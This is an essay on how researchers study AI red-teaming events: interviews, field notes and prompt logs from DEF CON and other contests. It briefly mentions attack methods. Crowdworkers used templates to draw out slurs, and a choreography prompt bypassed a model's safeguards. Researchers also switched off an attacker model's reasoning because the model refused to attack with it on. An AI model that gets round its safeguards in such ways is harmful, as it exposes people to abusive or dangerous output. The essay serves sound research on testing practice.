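David, who audits algorithmic systems, made the fullest version of this argument. A red-teamer tries as many things as possible but doesn't use the model in daily life. A model that draws every nurse as a white woman has a fault in theory, David said, but perhaps a less pressing one if nobody asks for pictures of nurses. He wanted companies to imagine possible harms before release and then study what happens to real users, including by talking to them.

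His reasoning works for mild faults that do damage through repetition, but badly for severe ones, because a single useful answer about making a weapon could matter even if people rarely ask. Companies also can't observe real use until they release the model, which may be too late for some faults.

Singh and colleagues build on the point about real users by proposing a "reasonable expectation of safety". They would ask whether a person used a system as its provider allowed, and whether the public thinks that person was entitled to rely on it. Their example is a man who booked flights after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The man hadn't attacked the chatbot, and a log of his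 conversation would have looked ordinary. The researchers argue for judging such cases this way, but they haven't tested the proposal at an event.

### What companies do with the results

Singh and colleagues see an imbalance of power in public red-teaming because companies ask people to judge systems that are already built. They compare red-teaming to reporting a post on social media, where a complicated objection has to fit into a few set categories. Taking part in a contest may improve the next model, but it doesn't give participants a say in whether a company should build it or what it should be for.

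The interviewees' more immediate complaint was that they didn't know whether their work had changed anything. After one exercise, David thought the developers might use his group's prompts to update their safety filters and might revise the content policy, but he never found out whether they did either. The researchers report that companies rarely told their hired consultants how they had dealt with the problems. Will called such exercises a bit of a waste of time when developers have no process for acting on the results.

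The Chinese interviews produced broadly similar findings. *Organization Matters* traces weak red-teaming to organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy", which ordinarily means rule by the mediocre. It draws on a theory of "decoupling" from studies of organisations, in which an organisation can adopt a policy without carrying it out, or carry it out faithfully without achieving its purpose. In either case, red-teaming may become a formality that uses up money and time while the serious risks remain.

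Two separate groups of interviewees described testing that was poorly connected to the decisions it was supposed to inform. Their agreement makes the finding more credible, but both studies rely heavily on testers, who see only part of what happens to their reports. David's account shows only that nobody told him about any changes. To find out whether any were made, a researcher would have to follow some reports through the company.

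A fault might also survive for technical reasons. Zhì, a specialist in AI governance, said that there is no equivalent of a security patch that a company can install before moving on. Gavin, the security practitioner, said that the remedy is often to change the software around the model rather than the model itself. Jasmine, who works on training models, can change a model's data but can't control how customers adapt it. She thinks the people who know how to reduce harm are far upstream of those with the power to do it.

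Paras described a step between finding a bad output and changing a policy, one that outsiders seldom hear about. Colleagues object to changing a policy over a single output, so someone has to look for similar cases, see whether they form a pattern, and decide whether an existing category of harm covers them. If none does, creating a new label takes a long time. He said companies use this measurement stage to show that a system is safe. While they measure one problem, they put off work on others. An event that gives a company a collection of striking examples therefore starts an argument inside the company, and the outcome depends partly on whose problem the company measures first.

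The two studies differ on when to test. Most of Singh and colleagues' interviewees preferred to red-team shortly before release, after other assessments. Jasmine's team did so only for major releases, because repeating the exercise for every small change would cost too much and slow experiments. *Organization Matters* instead recommends red-teaming at every stage of development.

Part of the disagreement may again be about what "red-teaming" means. The term can cover both a panel of outside doctors and lawyers, which no company could afford to convene every week, and an employee trying hostile prompts on a model, which can happen every day. *Organization Matters* argues for earlier testing because subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. Earlier testing would help only if it involved those users or someone who understood them. Otherwise the same testers would probably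 miss the same risks repeatedly.

### Contracts, pay and harm to red-teamers

Singh and colleagues found that confidentiality agreements can discourage red-teamers from reporting safety problems. Companies ask contracted red-teamers to sign these agreements so that the companies can safely share unfinished models. Some red-teamers also wrote or campaigned about AI in public, and they often chose not to tell the company that had hired them about safety problems they noticed, because reporting a problem might bring it under the agreement and prevent them from discussing it later.

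An observer would struggle to discover this, because a person who keeps quiet about something gives no visible sign of it, and the log would show at most an abandoned conversation. It emerged only in an interview, under a promise of anonymity.

The effects of pay are easier to trace in a log. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its models, some wrote a template asking for an insulting word for one group after another, each beginning with a different letter. They could complete many tasks this way without thinking about whether the attacks were useful. Singh and colleagues consider such shortcuts inevitable when people try to make a living from poorly paid tasks. An analyst who counted each variation as a separate attempt would record many attacks with very little variety.

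Emma, an academic who had red-teamed for several companies, thought the arrangement benefited both sides, because she learned something from each model that she could use on the next. But she had a salary, and she recognised that people who depended on these temporary contracts were in a different position. Philip, a policy specialist, suggested that governments and foundations should pay some red-teamers, so that their income wouldn't come from the companies whose models they test.

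*Organization Matters* also reports that vulnerable red-teamers were marginalised in their organisations. It connects this to earlier studies in which companies treated AI ethics work as a low-status chore and often left it to women and other under-represented groups. If these people are also the most likely to recognise certain harms, a company that ignores them loses information as well as treating them badly.

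In the essay *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024), Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues argue that social scientists and computer scientists should study red-teaming together. They want researchers to examine the values built into it, how companies organise the labour and how the work affects red-teamers psychologically. Their main reason is the history of content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Companies outsourced much of that work, and outsiders were slow to learn what it did to the moderators.

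This argument compares two jobs, so its strength depends on how alike they are. Both can involve reading abusive material for hours under a contract that offers little protection. But red-teamers have to think up the provocation themselves, whereas moderators judge what other people have written. That could make red-teaming more disturbing, or less so if it gives red-teamers a sense of control. The Korean study of students and stereotypes measured a rise in distress after 45 minutes, which gives the concern some support. Nobody has shown how the effect develops over months of paid work.

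### What different people noticed at DEF CON

The August 2023 contest has more published first-hand accounts than any other evaluation event, and each describes different things. The organiser who wrote AI Village's account remembered faulty logins, a network failure and the difficulty of grading, which were the problems he had to deal with that weekend. The Foreign Policy reporter sat with one participant long enough to see how she arrived at a stalker story. The students whom Singh and colleagues interviewed one to two months later talked about what the event might do for people like them, and said little about the organiser's problems or how participants worked with the models.

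Amari, a community college student, was pleased to spend time around experts and thought models would become safer as more people tested them. Amari also worried about inequality, saying that some eight-year-olds already use chatbots for their homework while many people in the Black community hadn't heard of the contest. Another student, who chose the name GNAReddy, recalled that many of her peers planned to go back to college and work on generative AI with their professors.

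Zuri, a third student, welcomed the chance to shift some power towards the public but suspected that the companies were improving their image while collecting data from people who might not understand what they were giving away. Neither the organisers' slides nor the press release mentions this possibility. The people who wrote them had worked for months to bring the companies and the students together, and had good reason to see the contest as an opportunity for both.

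Before the contest opened, Eryk Salvaggio, an artist interested in creative misuse of AI, advised organisers to look around the room and ask who is missing. Caroline Sinders, an artist and design researcher, said in her first interview, just after the contest, that people in civil society who work on online violence against women, as she does, keep being asked to test these systems. An organiser might count her attendance as evidence of a diverse group of testers, but for her it was one more request for the same few people's expertise.

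The witnesses also disagree about what people learn from such events. Gavin thought people who can make a model produce any output will learn not to trust it. GNAReddy's peers apparently left wanting to build things with the technology. Both could be true, even of the same person, but Singh and colleagues didn't ask participants about their trust in AI before and after the event. Their conclusion that public red-teaming educates people is plausible, and several interviewees believed it, but nobody measured what participants had learned.

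The participant from Tulsa, who chose the name Whistledown, was more sceptical. Whistledown estimated that most people in the room were complete beginners or just above that level, and compared the event to giving caviar to a baby. Whistledown thought it would have been better to start with something simple and make the tasks harder as people learned. This is one person's judgement three months later, and others in the room may have enjoyed the challenge. Singh and colleagues interviewed no other participant from any event after DEF CON, so they could compare this account only with their own observations, which they don't report on this point.

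Such differences are a reason to collect several accounts, but even combined, the accounts are incomplete. They all come from people who chose to attend, organise or report on the contest. None comes from someone who queued, sat down, made no progress and went home without telling anyone, though there were probably many such people among the more than 2,000 participants.

### No study yet joins field notes to a full log

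No published study seems to be presented as an event ethnography of an AI evaluation event and also to link field notes to the complete prompt log. Several studies have part of what this would require.

| Study | Main evidence | Did the researchers watch people testing? | Did they have a prompt log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 26 interviews and three events | Yes, but they report little of what they saw | They cite the published DEF CON data without analysing it |
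| Inie and colleagues | 28 interviews | Yes, in demonstrations for the interviewer | No |
| *Organization Matters* | 17 interviews | No | No |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 interviews | No | No |
| Organisers' report on DEF CON 31 | 17,469 conversations | They ran the event but published no field notes | Yes |
| *To Err is AI* | 200 flaw reports | Yes, as organisers and adjudicators | Yes, though the account centres on the reports |

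*To Err is AI* probably comes closest, because it was written by people who judged the participants and had both the records and first-hand knowledge of how they reached their decisions. But as judges, they were poorly placed to learn what participants thought of the judging. Inie and colleagues saw experts at work, but someone demonstrating an attack for an interviewer is likely to choose one that works.

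The gap has practical causes. A company that lets outsiders observe may not want to give them its log too, and an organiser who publishes a log usually removes the details that would link each conversation to a seat. The work also requires both people who can write field notes and people who can analyse thousands of conversations, and the two groups tend to publish in different places.

GNAReddy told Singh and colleagues that at the DEF CON contest she had asked a model about her small home town in India and received a general answer. The researchers classify this as a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, but the words they quote don't quite support that, since an answer can be vague without being false. If her conversation is in the published data, anyone who knew the town's name could find it and check what the model wrote. They could also read the rest of her session,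 although she had chosen to appear in the study under another name.

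## What observation adds and where it falls short

Nobody has measured what field notes add to a full prompt log, but taking them would be expensive. At the 2023 DEF CON contest, eight observers would have spent a total of about 94 hours watching 113 sessions, and perhaps as long again writing them up. Organisers could spend the same money on better software, a survey, interviews or an experiment. A camera would cost less than observers, but *To Err is AI* mentions that DEF CON prohibits photographs of large groups.

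### What participants were trying to do

Before each new conversation, the software could have participants select whether they are completing the task, exploring, or joking. At five seconds per selection, this would have taken the 2023 participants about 24 hours in total, or 39 seconds for each listed user. It would also have covered every conversation, while eight observers would have covered about 5%.

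A tick-box asking participants what they are trying to do is probably a better way to record their intentions than observation, because observers have to infer intentions from behavior, such as a joke from a laugh. An ethnographer could fairly object that people in a hurry click the first option, and that someone who starts a conversation seriously may end it trying to make a friend laugh. A few observers could therefore check the answers. If they noted 20 obvious jokes and participants had ticked "completing the task" for 15 of them, the analysts could judge how far to trust the other answers.

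Interviewees can explain why they made a choice, though people tidy up their memories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about datasets and articles that the interviewees had published. They chose interviews partly because companies keep red-teaming confidential and academic projects usually stay confidential until publication. At a contest, an interviewer could do better by opening the participant's own conversation log and asking why they changed tactics at a particular message. The log would also include the failed attempts that published work mostly leaves out. Ten minutes of this straight after a session might provide much of what an observer would have learned in 50 minutes.

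### Attempts that nobody typed

A testing platform could save text that participants delete before sending. Participants would need to agree to this separately, since few people expect anyone to keep words they didn't send. The saved drafts would still leave out ideas that participants never typed.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) went beyond observation by asking 11 people who test AI systems for a living to think aloud while rewriting prompts for about 50 minutes. The participants worked first by hand, then with a tool that offered set categories of risk and styles of attack, and finally with one that rewrote prompts in the voice of a character they had described. A ten-minute interview followed. One participant said that inventing a character felt like an experiment, but added, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Another never wrote in the first person.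 A log would have shown this reluctance only as milder prompts, and an observer might have seen only slow typing.

Thinking aloud works better than silent observation here. The study was small, the participants came through the researchers' own network, and everyone did the three exercises in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences between the exercises. Participants may also have written more cautiously because a researcher was listening. The method wouldn't work in a hall where 156 people are working, but organisers could invite a few of them to think aloud in a side room.

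An observer can still find moments worth asking about. Suppose a woman types for a minute, deletes everything, glances at her neighbour and starts again. The observer can note the time and briefly ask her about it when her turn ends. A survey with fixed questions would not cover this.

### Help and copying

Analysts can search a log for similar prompts, but similarity is weak evidence that one person copied another. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants who found a prompt that worked kept its frame and changed the role or the setting, so one person can produce many similar prompts. The researchers had also handed out templates, so two participants could have written similar prompts without ever talking. Some participants said they would have preferred examples of other people's successful prompts, which suggests that people at a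 contest will copy when they can.

Facilitators could record their own help by pressing a button at each table. Their records would be less detailed than an observer's notes but would cover the whole room.

Randomising who gets help first shows the effect of that help better than any amount of observation. In the invented hotel example, the facilitator chose which tables got his hint, so nobody could tell whether they succeeded because of the hint or because of how he chose them. Organisers could instead draw six of the twelve tables by lot, give them the hint at 10:15 and give it to the others at 10:35. The analyst would then compare the two groups over the 20 minutes in between. Every table would still get the hint, which matters if there are prizes.

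Such an experiment needs more tables than most events have. Suppose each table produces ten conversations in those 20 minutes, and tables differ enough for reasons other than the hint to give an intraclass correlation of 0.20. Each group's 60 conversations would then provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference in success rates between the groups would be about 27 percentage points, so the experiment would probably not detect the effect of a hint that doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%.

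The strongest argument for ethnography here is that it shows researchers which hint to test. Nobody would write "get it to tell you a story" into an experimental plan without having heard a facilitator say it or seen it work. An observer can also notice when something goes wrong during the experiment, such as people at a table without the hint overhearing it from the next table. Observation and experiment are therefore more useful together than either is alone, provided that observation comes first.

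### How graders settle doubtful cases

Organisers could require judges to type a reason for every decision. At 20 seconds per reason, the 6,384 submissions in 2023 would have taken about 35 hours of typing, or five hours for each of the seven judges. Many organisers would be reluctant to ask for that much, but they could require reasons only in doubtful cases.

The adjudicators in 2024 left a better record than most. Besides their logged messages to participants, they published some of the standard replies they developed during the event. According to *To Err is AI*, most of these replies came from the first stage of review, while later rejections dealt with problems specific to each report. A researcher could learn a lot from this material without having attended the event in Las Vegas.

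The adjudicators also negotiated in person over what would count as evidence. The organisers had meant the simple web interface as a warm-up before participants submitted data through a programming interface. During the event, the adjudicators and participants worked out ways to support a report using the web interface alone, and most of the successful reports relied on it. Volunteers took the participants' side in the discussions and helped them make their reports acceptable. The published account gives the outcome, but not who first proposed the change or which arguments the adjudicators rejected.

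An observer seems most worth the money at the adjudication table. The adjudicators sat together in a corner of the room, so one person could have heard many of their decisions, including reasons that somebody raised and then dropped, whereas a typed reason is usually the one a grader is prepared to defend. An audio recorder would capture the exact words for less money, if everyone who came to the table agreed to be recorded, but the researcher would need some way of knowing which report people meant by "this one".

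### Who isn't there

Observers can't see people who never came, and the log contains nothing about them. Organisers who want to know why a group stayed away should ask members of that group, ideally before the next event.

Some people attend but leave few traces. At the 2024 contest, 495 participants prepared 200 reports. The security engineer who became frustrated with the rules won nine bounties, not counting his bonus. If each bounty was for a separate report and every report had one author, at least 303 participants prepared none. The adjudicators say that many people lacked inspiration or found it hard to tell what an acceptable report looked like. They could hear this from people who came to the table for help, but had little chance to hear it from those who went home.

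A survey could ask all 303, although people who gave up are probably the least likely to answer an email about it. It would be better to have a volunteer at the exit ask, "Did you send anything in, and if not, what stopped you?" The volunteer wouldn't need ethnographic training, which helps more in the queue, where an observer may notice people reading the rules and walking away.

### Testing whether the notes improve the coding

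A team can measure the value of its field notes. Suppose it can match observers' notes to 120 conversations in a log. Coders first label the apparent aim of each conversation using only the log. The team then pairs conversations that have the same task, a similar length and the same first label, and tosses a coin to decide which conversation in each pair will come with its field notes.

A week later, the coders read everything again. They change 18 of 60 labels (30%) when they have the notes, and 5 of the other 60 (8%) when they have only the log. Because people change some labels on a second reading anyway, the notes account for only the difference, about 22 percentage points. With samples this small, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 35 points, and it would be wider if many of the conversations came from the same few tables.

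Coders who change a label after reading field notes may make it worse. An observer who wrongly took a smile to mean that someone was joking can lead a careful coder to abandon a correct label. Coders may also feel obliged to change something when a colleague has spent a weekend collecting the notes. The team could test for this by attaching notes from the wrong sessions to some further conversations, after warning the coders that a few notes would be wrong. If coders changed 15% of those labels, much of the apparent gain from the notes would come from suggestion.

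To find out whether the new labels are better, the team needs evidence that neither the coders nor the observers have seen. For aims, an interviewer who hasn't read the notes could replay each conversation to the participant within an hour and ask what they were trying to do. For harmful outputs, the team should ask an outside expert, such as a paediatrician for the advice about honey. The checkers should see changed and unchanged labels mixed together, without knowing which are which.

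The table adds a third matched set of 60, for which the coders read answers to an exit survey instead of field notes.

| Second reading | Labels changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong label to another | Net gain in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and field notes | 18 (30%) | 11 | 4 | 3 | 7 (12 points) |
| Log only | 5 (8%) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 (2 points) |
| Log and exit survey | 14 (23%) | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 (10 points) |

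On these numbers, the notes improve accuracy by 10 points more than a second reading does, which is less than half the improvement the changed labels suggested. The survey does almost as well, and a difference of one conversation in 60 does not justify paying eight observers, at least for this label. However, the comparison favours the survey, because the survey and the check both depend on what participants say about themselves. For a label such as "had help from a facilitator", the notes could easily have a clear advantage.

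The team should also check how the corrections change the success rate. Suppose 12 of the 60 conversations are successes, a rate of 20%, and the team learns from the notes that 12 of the failures were jokes. Without the jokes, the rate is 12 of 48, or 25%. But if the corrections turn as many successes into failures as failures into successes, the published rate may not change, and the notes would not have helped a developer who wanted only that rate.

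The test would take each coder about 18 hours, at three minutes per reading. A team could run it at a small event before deciding whether to send observers to a large one.

### Being watched

People may behave differently with an observer behind them, for example by trying harder, avoiding offensive prompts or performing for an audience. Ethnographers often reply that people get used to an observer, which is plausible over months of fieldwork in a village but not during a ten-minute session at a terminal.

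Researchers at these events can measure how being watched affects participants' behavior. Most ethnographers have no record of what people did while nobody was watching, but here the prompt log covers both watched and unwatched sessions. If the team randomly chooses which seats to watch among those whose occupants agreed to observation, it can compare the watched and unwatched seats on conversation length, number of submissions and success rate. In 2023, 113 watched sessions would have contained about 900 conversations. Even if conversations in the same session were as alike as those at a table in the hotel example, that sample would be large enough to detect a change of about four percentage points in the acceptance rate of 15.5%.

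It is important to draw only from people who agreed to be observed, because those who refuse may work differently even when no one is watching. Observers who move around can also compare the same person's prompts before and after an observer arrives. The log can't show whether people talked less to their neighbours with an observer nearby, but a team could check this by comparing notes taken close to a table with notes taken from across the room.

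### Short visits and closed rooms

Critics of short fieldwork complain about the loss of immersion. Aykut and colleagues quote a further warning about "parachute" ethnography, which relies too much on institutional records, media accounts and people's memories. A researcher who watches three sessions and takes the rest from the organisers' press release is doing this.

Conservation researchers answer that they keep coming back. Campbell and colleagues claim to know the history of the negotiations they study as well as a traditional ethnographer knows who does what work in a household. The same people attend conference after conference, and one researcher calls them "COP-junkies". Humane Intelligence similarly helped to run the DEF CON, Royal Society and Singapore AI contests, so a researcher could get to know its staff over several years. This approach doesn't work for participants, most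 of whom attend once, and it makes the researcher more likely to see events from the organisers' side.

Closed rooms are a harder problem. At UN climate conferences, badges determine who may enter which area. "The walls here are very thick," an activist said of the restricted zone in Glasgow in 2021. In AI, the most restricted rooms are inside the companies, where access terms may also limit what a visitor can publish. Studying public contests can't replace observing inside the companies, because developers choose what to show the public and probably test the most dangerous capabilities in private.

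In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader called for studies of powerful institutions and noted that such institutions are often unwilling to let researchers in. In 1997 another anthropologist, Hugh Gusterson, suggested relying less on participant observation and more on meeting people in many different places and gathering whatever material is available. A researcher studying an AI company could sensibly follow this advice by talking to former staff, attending public talks and reading court filings. But a study done this way lacks the advantages of direct observation, so readers should judge it as they would a set of interviews and documents.

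### What one event can support

Field notes are a poor basis for estimating how often something happens. Suppose observers watch 40 randomly chosen people and see a facilitator give three of them a wrong rule. That is 7.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 2% to about 20%. If the observers instead chose tables that looked interesting, the sample would not be random and even that interval would be unreliable.

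One well-documented case can disprove a general claim. If organisers state that everyone had the same instructions, a single dated note of a facilitator adding a rule is enough to show that they didn't. A case can also show how results go wrong, such as when graders relax a standard as the queue at their table gets long. Whether this happens at other contests depends on whether they have queues, tired graders and a standard that is easy to relax. Readers can check another event for those conditions, and researchers can later observe whether graders there relax the standard too.

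Field notes can record the order of events, but that isn't enough to show that one caused another. To find out what instructions do, Feffer and colleagues varied them while holding the attacking model and its settings fixed, which no observer at a live event could do. An organiser could do something similar with people by assigning two versions of a briefing at random, and the observer would record what each speaker actually said.

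### Notes that nobody else can read

Another team can download a published log, apply a different codebook and get a different answer. Field notes usually stay private because the researcher promised confidentiality to the people observed, so readers have to trust the person who wrote them.

Readers of other kinds of research can also lack access to the raw data. Feffer and colleagues don't publish their raw attacks and responses because the content is harmful, though they offer them to researchers and to the safety teams of affected developers. Deng and colleagues write in one place that one participant had no successes, and in another that the same participant got past a model's safeguards with a prompt about planning choreography. Both statements may be right if the count of successes left out some kinds of attack, but a reader can't check without the recordings.

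Researchers can let others check their field notes without publishing them in full. They can deposit a dated copy with their university before they start coding, so that nobody can rewrite the notes to fit the results. An outside researcher, bound by the same confidentiality promises, could then pick 20 claims at random from the draft and try to trace each one back to a note. If 17 have clear support, the researchers can report that figure and correct the other three. This might take two days. It tests what readers worry about most, whether the notes support the published claims, but it can't show that the observer saw events correctly in the first place.

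### When tests run unattended

During an unattended evaluation there are no people to observe, so the log can be a complete record of the test. But people decide beforehand what to run and afterwards what the results mean, and they make mistakes at both stages. SC Media (2026) reports that OpenAI staff disclosed at the Black Hat 2026 security conference that their team had made one evaluation task impossible by forgetting to upload a file. If 3 tasks in a set of 50 are impossible, even a perfect system scores 94%, and someone who reads only the score will attribute the missing 6% to the system.

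The choices behind an automated study can be surprisingly practical. Feffer and colleagues first sent their attacking model's prompts straight to the targets, but this didn't work, so they added a program that refined the prompts over several rounds. They also switched off the attacking model's step-by-step reasoning because the model refused to attack with it on. We can learn this without observing the researchers because they reported it, but many companies publish far less. The researchers also read some of the outputs, including accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm, so automating the attacks didn't spare people from exposure to such material.

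Small decisions about wording can have large effects. Deng and colleagues tested an automated attacker with and without characters they had written by hand. When the attacker took the part of a historical revisionist, 25.7% of attacks succeeded, 68% more than with no character. One practitioner in their study thought most of the machine's prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. Somebody has to notice that and decide whether it matters for the test.

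An ethnographer could follow one evaluation from the first draft of a task to the published score. The meeting about a surprising result would probably be the most informative. The team may suspect a broken task and rerun it if a model scores unusually badly, but be less inclined to check the task if the model scores as well as everyone hoped. An observer could record which results the team investigated, who asked for a rerun and what evidence persuaded the team to stop investigating.

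Much of this work already leaves written records, so cheaper methods than observation also work well here. Engineers keep old versions of their code and discuss faults in writing, and a researcher with access to those records could reconstruct many decisions without attending a meeting. The records are likely to miss problems that someone raised on a call but nobody wrote down. A company could reduce the need for an observer by requiring the team to log every rerun and the reason for it, which would be wise anyway.

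Singh and colleagues argue that red-teaming should examine the organisation that builds a model as well as the model. They point to research on disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, in which investigators traced failures partly to routine practices. Rerunning only the bad results in an evaluation is a routine of this kind. Prompt logs from separate runs would include the reruns, but someone would notice the habit only by comparing many logs and knowing what to look for.

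### Questions to ask of any study

A good ethnography of an AI evaluation, attended or not, should answer most of the following questions when it describes its methods.

- How much did the researchers watch, as a share of all the sessions or meetings, and who chose which ones? "Extensive observation" could mean 5% of the terminals or one afternoon.
- Which rooms, records and people were off limits, and who could remove text before publication?
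- Which findings depend on the notes? If every finding also appears in the log or the interviews, the observation may have been useful to the researchers, but the reader has no evidence of it.
- Did anyone try a cheaper method on the same question, such as a survey or a box to tick?
- Did the coders label the log before reading the notes, how many labels changed afterwards, and what independent evidence showed that the new ones were better?
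- What is the denominator of every rate, and does any rate come from scenes that an observer happened to notice?
- When the study says that one thing caused another, did somebody vary that thing deliberately? If not, which other explanations did the researchers check?
- Did watched sessions differ from unwatched ones in the log?
- Has anyone outside the team traced a sample of the claims back to the notes?
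- What did the researchers expect to find, and which observation most surprised them? A study in which every scene confirms the argument probably had its scenes picked to fit.
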